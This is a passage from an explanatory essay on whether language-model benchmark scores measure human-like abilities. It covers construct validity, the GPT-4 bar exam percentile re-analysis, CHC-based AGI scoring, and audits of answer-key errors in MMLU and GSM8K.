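# Do language model benchmark scores track human-like abilities, and are the measured capabilities stable over time?

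## What a benchmark score is and what people infer from it

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting which piece of text is likely to come next. Developers adjust billions of numerical parameters until the predictions fit a very large body of writing, then train the model further to follow instructions and solve problems. Researchers cannot tell what a model can do by reading its parameters, so they test it, usually with a benchmark. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, called items, with a scoring rule that allows researchers to compare models. Many benchmarks are named after a human ability or a school subject, such as reasoning, mathematics or coding, and companies, newspapers and governments quote the scores as evidence that a model has that ability. But a model might reach a person's score without the ability that a person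 would need for it, and the score might change with the wording of the questions, the conditions of the test or the next update of the model.

### From one item to a percentage

Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU), for years one of the most popular benchmarks, contains about 16,000 multiple-choice questions on 57 topics, including anatomy and law (Ananya, *AI's understanding and reasoning skills can't be assessed by current tests*). A science question in this format might be "Which part of a cell releases most of the energy in sugar?", with the choices (A) nucleus, (B) ribosome, (C) mitochondrion and (D) cell membrane.

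Testers give the model the item through a harness, which is the software, prompts, tools and limits they use to run a model on a benchmark. The harness puts the question and the four options into a prompt, usually with an instruction on how to format the answer and sometimes with a few solved examples. The model then assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. Some harnesses take whichever of the letters A, B, C and D has the highest probability as the answer. Others let the model write freely, sometimes including pages of reasoning, and a short program searches the output for a final letter. The item scores 1 if the letter is C and 0 otherwise. A sound explanation also scores 0 if the program doesn't recognise the format of its final answer.

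The score is the mean of these ones and zeros. A model that gets 900 of 1,000 items right scores 90%, and blind guessing among four options would give about 25%. If the items are a random sample of similar questions, the standard error of a proportion p over n items is √(p(1 − p)/n). Here that is just under one percentage point, so the model's accuracy on the whole pool probably lies between 88% and 92%. With 200 items, the range widens to 86–94%. On most services, the model's output is also partly random, so a repeat run can give a slightly different score. The score doesn't show which items the model got wrong, so two models at 90% may have failed on entirely different questions.

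### From the percentage to a claim

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025), a review of 445 benchmarks, treats a benchmark as a chain from a phenomenon to a task, a metric and finally a claim. A reader who sees only the score cannot check the links between them. The phenomenon, which psychologists call the construct, is the ability that a test is meant to measure, such as reasoning. In GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, the construct is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to give short answers to the problems, and the metric is an exact match with the answer key.

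Concluding from a score of 90% on a science test that a model "has expert scientific understanding" takes several inferences. Michael Kane, a theorist of educational testing, separated the inferences that such a conclusion needs when the candidate is human, and *Assessment for Licensing and Certification* (Margolis, Lipner and Buckendahl, 2025) lists them as scoring, generalization, extrapolation, and interpretation or use. The conclusion holds only if all four do. Scoring converts the answers into a mark, assuming that the candidate took the test under standard conditions and had not seen the questions. Generalization goes from that mark to the mark the candidate would get on all items of the same kind. Extrapolation goes from test questions to work outside the test, such as designing an experiment or finding the flaw in a manuscript. Interpretation or use means describing the result with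 a word such as "understanding" or basing a decision on it, such as letting the model screen grant proposals. Margolis and colleagues observe that testing organisations find scoring and generalization much easier to support than the other two.

If human specialists average 85% on a benchmark and a model scores 90%, the model is often described as "better than experts". The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, whom Ananya quotes, objects that beating people on a benchmark named after a general ability is not the same as beating them at the ability. Still, people can't simply avoid inferring abilities from scores. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, points out that users care little about a mathematics score in itself. They want to know whether a system can do mathematics, because that determines whether it can file their taxes or teach their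 children.

Saying that a model has "expert scientific understanding" combines three claims that need separate evidence. The weakest is that the model performs well on tasks of this kind. A much stronger claim is that it has the ability the test measures in people, and so can be expected to do whatever else that ability lets people do. Anyone who relies on the score next month, in another program or with other wording, is also claiming that the result holds across versions and settings. The first and third claims can be true even if the second is false. For example, a pocket calculator does long division better than any accountant and does it the same way every day, but nobody thinks it understands a balance sheet as an accountant does.

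Drift is a change over time in the behavior of a model offered under the same name. Churn is the share of items whose chance of a correct answer changes reliably, in either direction, between two versions. A new version that fails 50 of the 1,000 science items the old one passed, and passes 50 the old one failed, still scores 90%, but churn is 10%.

### How psychologists check what a test measures

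Psychologists faced this problem long before there were language models. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) defined a construct as "some postulated attribute of people, assumed to be reflected in test performance", and asked how anyone could defend the claim that a test measures it. In their example, scores on a test correlate .50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. Using the scores to predict sweating needs no further defence, but calling the test a measure of proneness to anxiety does, because it might measure academic ambition instead. A correlation with an established anxiety scale would support the anxiety reading, and the absence of any correlation with career aims would count against ambition. The construct gets its meaning from this web of expected relations, which Cronbach and Meehl called a nomological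 network. Construct validity now means the degree to which evidence supports reading a score as a measure of the named construct, and no single coefficient settles it.

Evidence from content shows whether a test's items sample the whole field that its name covers. Yanai Elazar, a language-model researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, told Ananya that two well-known benchmarks of common sense, the Winograd Schema Challenge and WinoGrande, only test whether a model can tell what a pronoun refers to. That task may require common sense, but it leaves out much of what common sense includes.

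Internal structure is the pattern of agreement among the items. If a test measures one trait, people who do well on some items should tend to do well on the others. Researchers summarise such patterns with latent factors, which are unobserved variables inferred from how scores vary together. A general factor is a single latent factor whose higher values go with higher scores on every test in a set. Agreement among items does not show what causes it. Cronbach and Meehl cite a data-interpretation test whose scores depended heavily on a habit of answering "probably true" rather than "certainly true", whatever the question.

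The best-known account of human abilities, the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, rests on evidence of this type. It places a general ability at the top, broad abilities below it, and narrow ones, such as memory span or finding the rule behind a series, at the bottom. Raymond Cattell distinguished fluid reasoning, which people use to solve unfamiliar problems, from the knowledge they acquire through schooling and culture. His student John Horn added other broad abilities, including visual processing and speed, but never accepted the general ability above them. John Carroll reanalysed more than 460 data sets and published the three-level scheme in 1993. The theory describes how people differ. For example, people with large vocabularies also tend to be better than average at puzzles. It does not follow that every system that does well on vocabulary items will do well on puzzles, or that it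 solves them as people do.

A test should agree with other measures of the same construct and disagree with measures of different ones. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, called these requirements convergent and discriminant validation and proposed checking them together by measuring several traits with several methods each. Their classic example of a test that fails is a 1930s test of social intelligence. Its memory, comprehension and vocabulary parts correlated only .23 to .31 with one another, but .31 to .48 with the parts of a general mental test that used the same kind of task. The scores depended more on the kind of task than on any social ability, and the data gave no reason to treat social intelligence as a separate ability.

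Criterion validity is how well a score predicts an outcome outside the test, such as the quality of finished work. Cronbach and Meehl remark that an employer does not care whether a worker can manipulate blocks but may care a good deal about what the block test predicts. Evidence of criterion validity is the most practical kind, and it bears directly on the claim that a model performs well. It does not explain why the score predicts the outcome, and it is only as good as the measure of that outcome.

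By 1995 the psychologist Samuel Messick wanted to stop treating these as separate validities. In *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, he treats them all as evidence about what a score means, and argues that validity belongs to that meaning and not to the test. The same test can therefore support one interpretation of its scores but not another. Messick says a test can go wrong by leaving out important parts of the construct, as the pronoun benchmarks do with common sense, or by producing scores that depend on something outside it. That outside factor can make a test too easy as well as too hard. For example, a musician who happens to have practised the piece set for a sight-reading exam gets a mark that doesn't show how well they sight-read. A similar problem arises when a language model's training data contains test items or their answers, which is called contamination. Coaching also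 raises this worry. Cronbach and Meehl reason that the test still measures something worth having if coaching improves schoolwork along with the score, but not if it improves only the score.

Reliability, a weaker requirement than validity, is how closely repeated measurements of the same person or model agree. A bathroom scale that reads 70 kilograms three times in a minute for someone who weighs 66 is reliable but wrong. Campbell and Fiske put reliability and validity on one continuum, with agreement between very similar methods showing reliability and agreement between very different methods showing validity. Getting the same score from a model on the same benchmark every day is therefore evidence only of reliability.

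A test has measurement invariance if it relates to its construct, the ability it is meant to measure, in the same way in two groups or at two times. If two children are equally good at arithmetic, but one is a native English speaker and the other arrived in the country three months ago, the newcomer will score lower on a test of English word problems, and a teacher who compares their scores will misjudge their arithmetic. Individual items can also cause this problem. An item shows differential item functioning if people from different groups with the same overall score have different chances of answering it correctly. For example, a problem about cricket might be harder for American pupils than for Indian pupils who do equally well on the rest of the test. Comparing a model with people means comparing groups, and comparing this year's model with last year's means comparing across time, so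 someone has to check that measurement invariance holds in both cases.

Schimmack argues in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few researchers carry out Cronbach and Meehl's programme for validating tests, and that the construct validity of many popular measures is unknown. Psychologists' use of a human test is therefore not enough reason to treat it as a gold standard.

### Why a licensing exam can work for people

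A licensing exam can control entry to a profession with only a few hundred questions, largely for two reasons. First, the exam is one check among several, because licences usually also require a course of education and a period of supervised work, as Margolis and colleagues note. Second, a person can hardly learn enough law or medicine to pass without also learning to read long documents, keep track of a matter from week to week and ask when something is unclear. The exam need not test these skills, because most people who pass have them.

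Even so, the testing organisation ETS quotes the 2014 professional standards, under which a credentialing exam should show that candidates have acquired the knowledge, skills and judgment for effective performance, but is not meant to predict how an individual will do in a specific job. A doctor who picks the right treatment on paper may not choose it on the ward, and patient care also depends on communication and teamwork. A language model has no degree or years of supervised practice to support its exam result, and it may lack the skills that people who pass usually have. Some researchers object to giving models human exams at all. If models do take them, inferring competence from a pass requires new evidence.

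### GPT-4 and the bar exam, 2023

In a well-known case, OpenAI announced at the launch of GPT-4 in March 2023 that the model had passed a simulated Uniform Bar Examination, the test for new lawyers in many American states, with a score around the top 10% of test takers. The exam has a maximum of 400 points, half for 200 multiple-choice questions and half for written work. OpenAI gave the score as 298, while ABA Journal's *Latest version of ChatGPT aces bar exam with score nearing 90th percentile* gives 297. Both scores are well above Arizona's high pass mark of 273.

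Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, accepted GPT-4's score of 298 for the sake of argument and asked where the percentile came from. The exam's makers publish no percentiles, and OpenAI had not documented its own. A chart for the February 2019 Illinois exam shows a figure near 90. But most people who take the exam in February have already failed it in July, and they score lower than the July candidates. Martínez therefore estimated the percentile of the same score among other groups of test-takers.

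| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Written part |
|---|---|---|---|
| February candidates, Illinois | about 90th percentile | 95th | 69th |
| July candidates, Illinois | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time candidates | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| Those who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

He assumed that first-time candidates' scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 287.6, and he calculated its spread from New York's pass mark and pass rate. By this estimate, about 62% of first-timers score below GPT-4 and 31% score below 270, the most common pass mark. Of every 100 first-timers, then, about 69 pass and 31 of those score below GPT-4, which puts it at the 45th percentile of those who pass. The figure in the paper's abstract is 48th, but its text and arithmetic support 45th. According to VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?*, the researchers behind the original test rejected his conclusion.

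The re-analysis does not overturn the pass. Martínez repeated the multiple-choice part and got 75.6% correct, against 75.7% in the original. He had less confidence in the essay marks, because the graders were lawyers without training as bar examiners. They used no formal rubric and relied partly on comparison with sample answers whose scores were unknown. The re-analysis did change how the score should be interpreted, because 298 is outstanding among test-takers who are mostly repeating the exam but middling among those who qualify.

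Even a better percentile would not have settled whether GPT-4 had a lawyer's competence. Martínez doubts that the exam is a good proxy for that competence even in people, since it covers general law rather than the law of any particular state and consists largely of tasks that lawyers do not perform. He adds that a model trained on an enormous body of text is in effect taking a closed-book exam with the book open. The table also shows that, among those who passed, GPT-4 stood at the 69th percentile in multiple choice but the 15th in writing, although people who do well on one part probably tend to do well on the other. The size of that gap is uncertain because the essay marks are doubtful, but a gap of this kind is what one would expect if skills that usually occur together in people can occur separately in the model.

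GPT-4 is far behind the models of late 2026. The strongest of these often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they have proved mathematical conjectures that had been open for decades. Many benchmarks that were hard in 2025 are now saturated, meaning that top models score too close to the maximum for the benchmark to distinguish between them. Failures from 2023 or 2024 are evidence about the models and testing methods of those years, not about the limits of current models.

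## Whether tests and ability categories made for humans apply to language models

The doubt about what GPT-4's bar exam result meant applies to any test made for people. Some researchers hold that no such test can measure a human trait in a model until someone validates it on models. Others reply that an ability is whatever lets a system do a kind of task reliably, so a good test of the task also measures the ability, whether a person or a model takes it.

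### Why a human test may not carry over

Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, compare giving a human test to a language model to attaching a heart rate monitor to a robot arm. The monitor may show a number, but the robot has no pulse, and a reading of zero would not mean it had died.

Their argument starts from how psychologists build a test. Psychologists propose a construct to explain some range of human behaviour, such as the five traits of the Big Five model of personality. They write items that should reflect each trait in a particular population, say English-speaking adults aged 18 to 89, and try them on a sample. Factor analysis, a statistical method for finding latent factors, shows how strongly each item depends on each trait, and the psychologists revise the items until the pattern matches the proposed construct. Only then do they score individuals and predict how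 they will behave. The meaning of a score depends on all of these steps, and Sühr and colleagues find two points where this process fails when the test-taker is a language model.

Population mismatch arises because the model does not come from the population on which psychologists calibrated the items, so its answers may depend on the trait more weakly than a person's do, or on something else. Construct mismatch is a more fundamental problem. Psychologists devised the construct to summarise the behaviour of creatures with bodies and social lives, and if models follow other regularities, the trait may not exist in them. Lin (2027) makes the same point in *From Prompts to Constructs*, drawing on a causal theory of validity in which a test measures an attribute only if the test-taker has the attribute and changes in it cause changes in the score. A model may agree with "I worry about the future",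 but human anxiety presupposes a persisting self and a body that a threat could harm, and nobody has established that current models have either.

Researchers can check for population mismatch with data. In the simplest model, the answer X to an item is

X = α + λξ + ε

where ξ is the person's level of the trait, λ is the item's loading (how strongly the answer depends on the trait), α is a constant and ε is noise. Measurement invariance holds if people and models at the same level of ξ give the same distribution of answers, which requires, among other things, the same α and λ in both groups. Sühr and colleagues work through an item from a Big Five questionnaire, "I am someone who is inventive, finds clever ways to do things". In a sample of 470 people, its loading on open-mindedness was .60, so the trait accounted for .60², or 36%, of the variance in the answers. When they gave the questionnaire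 to a 2023 version of GPT-4 100 times, the loading was .25, which leaves the trait with about 6% of the variance. The item loaded almost as strongly, at .24, on neuroticism.

This example is weaker than the argument it illustrates. The human loadings describe differences between 470 people, while the model's describe differences between 100 runs of one system, which is more like questioning one person 100 times. On 18 of the 60 items, GPT-4 gave the same answer in every run, so the analysis had to omit them. Sühr and colleagues concede that treating a model as a population is disputable. Personality items also have no right answer, whereas a model that answers a mathematics item correctly has at least produced the solution, whatever else the item measures in people.

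Average scores similar to humans' would be no better evidence. On a five-point scale, human averages on the Big Five traits lie between about 2.9 and 3.7, close to the midpoint. Because the questionnaire words some items in reverse, a model that always picks the same option also scores near the midpoint. Sühr and colleagues therefore want tests that a false claim about a trait would probably fail.

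Sühr and colleagues do not want to abolish benchmarks. When researchers rebuilt the test sets of two well-known image benchmarks, the models' accuracy changed but their order stayed much the same, so a benchmark can rank models without measuring a trait. Sühr and colleagues add that such rankings are stable only among models with the same training data, so they cannot be used to compare models with people.

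### Skill without general ability

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, explains why the same score can justify a conclusion about a person but not about a machine. Nobody is born knowing chess, so people who play it well must have learned it using a general ability to acquire skills, which they can also use for other tasks. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997 without any such ability, and neither the program nor what its builders had learned was useful beyond similar board games.

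We can infer intelligence from skill only if general ability is the only way to get the skill. Chollet argues that this is true for people, but that developers can give a machine skill by building in knowledge of the task or supplying enough training data. He imagines a program that stores a huge number of situations from a video game, each with the right action, and responds to a new situation by looking up the nearest stored one. With unlimited data it could master any video game, yet it could deal with almost nothing new. His real example is OpenAI Five, which beat top players of the video game Dota 2 after 45,000 years' worth of play. Within days of its public release, players who were not champions had found ways to beat it reliably.

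Chollet therefore defines intelligence as how efficiently a system turns prior knowledge and experience into new skills, over a stated range of tasks and allowing for how far those tasks differ from what it already knows. To measure this, testers need tasks that are new to both the system and its developers, and must know what knowledge and practice the system started with. He designed the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of abstract visual puzzles, for this purpose.

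*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a reply to Chollet written as a dialogue, questions whether the everyday notion of intelligence reduces to efficient learning, though it describes efficient learning as one sign of intelligence. Chollet himself says that performance on a task is the right measure when one only wants the system to do that task. His 2019 comparison of deep learning systems to the lookup program is also out of date, since OpenAI's model o3 scored 87.5% on ARC in December 2024, in a run that used a very large amount of computing. By Chollet's reasoning, that score shows intelligence only to the extent that the model had not practised on similar puzzles. Outsiders can rarely check this, because the leading companies do not publish their training data.

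### Whether any finite test can stand for a general ability

Chollet objects to how a system achieved its score, while Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) object to the tests themselves in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*. The title comes from a Sesame Street children's book about a museum that claims to hold everything in the world, in rooms as arbitrary as one for carrots. They argue that every benchmark is a finite collection, put together by particular people at a particular time and place. Because abilities such as "language understanding" have no such limits, they conclude that no benchmark can represent them. Adding more tasks doesn't solve this, just as adding more rooms wouldn't make the museum complete.

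Their main cases are GLUE, a benchmark of general language understanding, and ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures. GLUE's creators asked colleagues for ideas and narrowed 30 proposals to about nine tasks without a guiding theory of language, largely on practical grounds such as licensing, file formats and whether models still had room to improve. ImageNet's founder described the project as an attempt to map the entire world of objects, but 45% of its pictures came from the United States and only about 1% from China. Companies later treated high scores as signs of general ability. In January 2021, for example, Microsoft called its model's better-than-human score on GLUE's successor a milestone toward general AI.

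A finite test, such as a driving test, can support a conclusion about a much larger set of tasks if someone has defined that set and sampled from it fairly. Nobody had done this for "language understanding" in the case of GLUE, or for "the world of objects" in the case of ImageNet. The objection is therefore strong against a benchmark of "general reasoning" and much weaker against one of grade-school word problems. This fits Raji and colleagues' advice to use benchmarks for concrete, well-defined tasks and to study broader abilities by other means, such as audits and error analysis. *Benchmarks as Microscopes* (2024) extends the criticism to language models and to collections of many benchmarks, but concedes that claims of general ability are hard to disprove conclusively.

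### Defining an ability by what a system does

The philosophers Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, defend a functional definition of ability. They define "performance" as how closely a system's behaviour meets the standard of success on a task, and "competence" as the system's computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. Memorising a huge table of sums does not make a model competent at addition, because it still fails on sums outside the table. Since neither definition refers to humans, a model that has learned a general procedure for adding is competent even if no human adds that way. Millière and Rathkopf use the term "mechanistic chauvinism" for denying a model's competence merely because its procedure is not a human one.

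Under this functional definition, a pocket calculator really can do long division, even though it lacks the separate ability to interpret a balance sheet. A high score is not enough to establish an ability, because the system must also succeed on new cases. Defenders of the definition agree with Chollet on this point. The definition also does not justify assuming that a model that can add can do whatever else people who add can do.

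Human categories are also useful because they give people and machines shared units. An employer choosing between a human translator and a model needs one description of the job that covers both. Chollet warns against using human taxonomies of ability as a strict template, but he considers a human frame of reference necessary because people can currently assess intelligence meaningfully only on tasks that matter to them. Millière and Rathkopf would start from human abilities and revise the categories as evidence about models comes in. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) proposes units meant to be independent of the items in any particular benchmark.

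Defenders of the functional view also argue that failures can mislead as much as successes. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) borrows the distinction between competence and performance from the linguist Noam Chomsky. A native speaker who once says "I swimmed" still knows the past tense of "swim". Infants drop their toys as if they knew nothing of gravity, but they may just have poor control of their hands. When psychologists gave them a test that required only looking, the infants stared longer at objects that seemed to float without support, as if surprised. But removing an obstacle does not always reveal a hidden ability. Chimpanzees cannot pronounce English, so researchers raised one, Nim Chimpsky, with sign language. He learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar.

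Firestone asks for "species-fair" comparisons, in which testers put human limits on machines, put machine limits on people, or adapt the task to each. Millière and Rathkopf describe a case in which a fairer comparison changed the result. One team had found that people beat language models at matching verbs to their subjects in deeply nested sentences, but only the people had received instructions, training and feedback for the task. When another researcher put a few worked examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better. The required answer format can also hide a model's ability. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) mentions models without instruction training that cannot answer in the form a false-belief test requires, but may still assign a higher probability to the right continuation.

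People can also perform worse than critics assume. The philosopher Cameron Buckner calls the practice of judging other minds against an inflated idea of human competence "anthropofabulation", and *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* applies the term to comparisons with neural networks.

An enthusiast could use this defence to blame every failure on some obstacle. To avoid that, as the infant and chimpanzee examples show, anyone who blames an obstacle should name it, remove it without giving away the answer, and accept the result if performance does not recover.

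### Scoring models on ten human abilities

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) make the most direct use of human categories in *A Definition of AGI*. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI with at least the range of cognitive abilities, and the skill in each, that a well-educated adult has, and they take the abilities they test from CHC theory. Kevin McGrew, who combined Carroll's scheme with Cattell and Horn's, is a co-author. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), Hendrycks and colleagues started from 16 broad abilities in McGrew's work and omitted six physical or sensory ones. Each of their ten abilities is worth 10 points.

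| Ability | What the tasks require | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Understanding and producing text | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Solving unfamiliar problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Holding and updating information during a task | 2 | 4 |
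| Long-term memory storage | Learning new things and keeping them | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling knowledge fluently, without inventing it | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Interpreting and producing images and video | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm, music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Doing simple tasks quickly | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

Each ability is made up of narrower ones that are scored separately. In on-the-spot reasoning, for example, induction is worth 4 points, deduction 2, understanding what other people believe 2, planning 1 and adaptation 1. The adaptation task is a card-sorting test in which the test-taker must infer an unstated rule from feedback. GPT-5 got full marks for deduction, understanding beliefs and planning, half marks for induction and none for adaptation. Both models scored zero for long-term memory storage, which covers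 requests such as summarising the ending of a novel draft that the user shared the day before.

The scheme answers part of the complaint from Raji and colleagues, who said that a genuine test of general ability would choose its tasks systematically or from a theory of the abilities concerned. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) considers the ten abilities' being fixed in advance a strength, because no system can pass by excelling at a convenient few. It also separates the theory, which is older than the dispute about AGI, from later decisions about how to adapt and weight the tests and certify a result.

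Hendrycks and colleagues describe tasks and give examples rather than a fixed set of items, and they expect people to grade systems by hand with the best tests available at the time. This makes it harder for developers to train on the test, but it leaves much to judgement, so two graders may reach different totals. Hendrycks and colleagues also acknowledge that equal weights are only one reasonable choice. The choice greatly affects the total, because GPT-5 earned 36 of the 40 points for knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics and reasoning, but 21 of the 60 points for everything else.

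Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects to the adding itself. An ordinary average lets strength in one ability make up for a total lack of another, whereas a mind that cannot store memories is impaired however much mathematics it knows. He replaces the average with the generalised mean of the ability scores s₁ to sₙ,

Mₚ = ((s₁ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ)/n)^(1/p)

which is the ordinary average at p = 1 and gives more weight to the lowest scores as p falls. At p = 0 it becomes the geometric mean, the nth root of the product of the scores. Averaging the results over all values of p from −1 to 1 gives GPT-5 24% and GPT-4 7%. (Fourati starts from an ordinary average of 58% for GPT-5, where the current version of the original paper has 57%.)

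The stricter figures also depend on choices. A single zero makes the geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaces each zero with a millionth. This gives GPT-5 a score of 16% at p = 0, but using a thousandth instead would give it about 31%. He also points out that 24% is closer than 58% to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, a harder successor to Chollet's puzzles, on which two versions of the model scored about 10% and 18%. This is weak support, because the share of puzzles solved and the share of human breadth are not measured on the same scale. His basic objection does not depend on any of these numbers, and Hendrycks and colleagues largely accept it. They warn that a system with a total of 90% and no long-term memory would have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend reporting all ten scores alongside the total.

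The ten categories may not describe models at all. CHC theory summarises how abilities vary across people, and scores for two models cannot show whether abilities vary in the same way across models. Hendrycks and colleagues adapted the tests without re-estimating how the tasks relate to the abilities, a step that Sühr and colleagues say is necessary. Factor analysis could test whether the categories reappear in the scores of many models.

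The two sides also disagree about workarounds. A model can make up for poor long-term memory by fitting a whole codebase into its context window, the text it can process at one time, and it can search documents instead of recalling facts. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions" that create an illusion of generality. Millière and Rathkopf would not deny that a model has an ability just because the mechanism is unfamiliar. But Hendrycks and colleagues also object to how well these workarounds perform, because long contexts take a lot of computation and fail on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated information. That objection no longer holds if a model with notes and search tools can do such work reliably.

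### What each position leads one to expect

If Sühr and colleagues are right, test items will relate to one another differently in models and in people, and some items will be much harder for one group than for the other even when the groups' total scores match. A human test will also predict a model's behaviour outside the test less well than it predicts a person's. If items had similar factor loadings in both groups and the test predicted behaviour equally well for both, that would be strong evidence against their view. A general factor across benchmarks would not be enough to refute it, because larger models with more training data might do better on everything without having anything like human general intelligence.

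A general factor is not enough to support the approach of Hendrycks and colleagues. Scores on different reasoning tests should also correlate more strongly with one another than with scores on memory tests, and a low score on one ability should predict poor performance on new tasks that depend on it. If scores instead group by question format or by the company that trained the model, the human categories have little predictive value.

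If Chollet is right, a score achieved by preparing for a benchmark should drop on tasks that neither the developers nor the model could prepare for, even when people find those tasks no harder. More training on a benchmark should raise the model's score on it but do little for other tasks that require the same ability in people. Raji and colleagues' argument implies that a high rank on a "general" benchmark will poorly predict performance in a particular job, and that choosing different but equally reasonable tasks could change how the models rank.

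The functional view predicts that performance will survive changes of wording, names and numbers that leave the task the same, and that some failures will disappear when testers remove an irrelevant obstacle. It makes no prediction about whether models fail on the same items as people. Strange errors would count against a human-like organisation of abilities, but not against the abilities themselves. Because the view defines an ability by what a system does reliably, it also requires repeated tests of an unchanged model to agree. If a company changes the model behind a name, the old score describes the earlier model, which users may no longer be getting.

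## Audits of how benchmarks are built

Testing those predictions requires running models, but reviewers can also learn a good deal about a benchmark by reading its documentation, working through its items and checking its answer key. Such audits have found faults in nearly every benchmark they covered, including some of the most widely quoted. Because of these faults, many conclusions drawn from scores have weak support, though they may still be true.

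### What benchmark papers leave out

Bean and colleagues started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189. GPT-4o mini, a small language model, screened out papers that did not introduce a benchmark of model abilities, and 29 experts read the remaining 522 and kept 445. For each paper, an expert answered a fixed list of questions (a codebook) about what the benchmark measures, where its items come from, how it scores answers and how the authors defend their conclusions.

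Most of the papers (78.2%) define the construct they set out to measure. But 47.8% of those definitions are of constructs with no agreed meaning, such as harmlessness, so only about 41% of the benchmarks have a widely accepted definition of what they measure. Many benchmarks (42.6%) take at least some items from earlier ones. Convenience sampling (using whatever data is easy to get) supplied all the items in 12.3% of benchmarks and some of the items in another 27.0%. Bean and colleagues illustrate the danger with AIME, an American mathematics competition. Contestants may not use calculators, so the questions contain numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, and a model's score would not predict how well it handles larger numbers.

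Only 53.4% of the papers offer any evidence of construct validity. The reviewers set a low bar for this evidence, counting even an author's suggestion that the design better reflects what users want. Only 16.0% use uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models, so readers often cannot tell whether a two-point lead is due to chance.

The eight recommendations in the review address four kinds of fault.

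| Fault | How common it is | Recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| The meaning of the score is unclear | 21.8% give no definition; 46.6% give no evidence of validity | Define the construct; justify the claim that the tasks measure it |
| The items do not represent the construct | 42.6% reuse items from other benchmarks; 39.3% rely at least partly on convenience samples | Sample items systematically; state the limitations of reused data |
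| The score depends on something else | 21.1% require some answers in a structured format, which can itself be hard for a model | Measure only the construct; prepare for contamination; analyse the errors |
| Differences between models may be chance | 84.0% report no uncertainty estimates or tests | Use statistical methods to compare models |

A benchmark can fall short on several of these points and still be useful. Bean and colleagues find that GSM8K lacks an error analysis and is probably contaminated, but they judge it generally valid for grade-school mathematics. They object only to treating it as a test of logical reasoning. Similarly, a paper that presents no evidence of validity may describe a good test.

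The percentages are approximate. A second reviewer coded 46 of the papers, and agreement with the first was .524 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also omits benchmarks that companies publish without peer review.

*Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) reviews about 100 critical papers from 2014 to 2024, in fields from computer science to sociology. The team, at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, found the papers by starting with well-cited critiques and following citations in both directions. They sorted the complaints, which go beyond technical design, into nine groups. Some concern incentives. Companies use high scores in their marketing, so they gain little by publishing weaknesses. Others concern relevance. One study compared the tasks for which clinicians wanted AI with existing medical benchmarks, and found no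 benchmarks for the most urgently requested tasks. Another study examined a model that seemed to detect collapsed lungs in X-rays but had learned to spot the chest drains that doctors insert to treat them. Its performance fell by more than 20% when researchers removed the images with drains.

Poor documentation makes such problems hard to find. Eriksson and colleagues cite an audit of 24 leading language model benchmarks, only four of which came with scripts for reproducing the results. Their review collected only critical papers, so it shows what can go wrong but not how often.

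### Errors in questions and answer keys

Even a carefully designed benchmark gives misleading scores if its answer key is wrong. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema, Leang and colleagues, 2024) estimates that 6.49% of MMLU's questions contain errors, based on a check by 14 experts of 100 questions from each of its 57 subjects. The rate varies widely by subject. In virology, 57% of the checked questions had errors, and the key gave the wrong answer for about a third of those checked. The key to one formal logic question accepts (F ∧ L) ∧ ¬C and rejects F ∧ L ∧ ¬C, although the two formulas mean the same thing. An econometrics question refers to an "equation 16" that it doesn't include.

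Leaving out the faulty virology questions raised the score of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B from 57% to 93%, and its rank from 16th to joint first. The change in score is more important than the change in rank, because it shows that the leading models knew around 90% of the material when they had seemed to know little more than half. The ranks were close together, since only 43 sound questions remained and Llama got 40 right while the models in fifth place got 39. The first ranking also covered many more models than the second.

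In law and formal logic, models did about as well on the faulty questions as on the sound ones, or better. A model that knows the subject should disagree with a wrong answer key, so Gema and colleagues suspect that the models had memorised these questions in training.

Older benchmarks have similar problems. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) gave several models questions from fifteen of them and inspected by hand every question that at least one model got wrong. They corrected wrong keys and removed ambiguous or impossible questions, such as a GSM8K problem that mentions ten cattle stalls at the start and twenty by the end. A perfect score should be possible on the resulting "platinum" benchmarks. Their tables list 27 faulty items among 300 from GSM8K, or 9%, although they give 5% in the text. The true number may be higher, since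 the method misses any faulty question on which all the models agree with the key.

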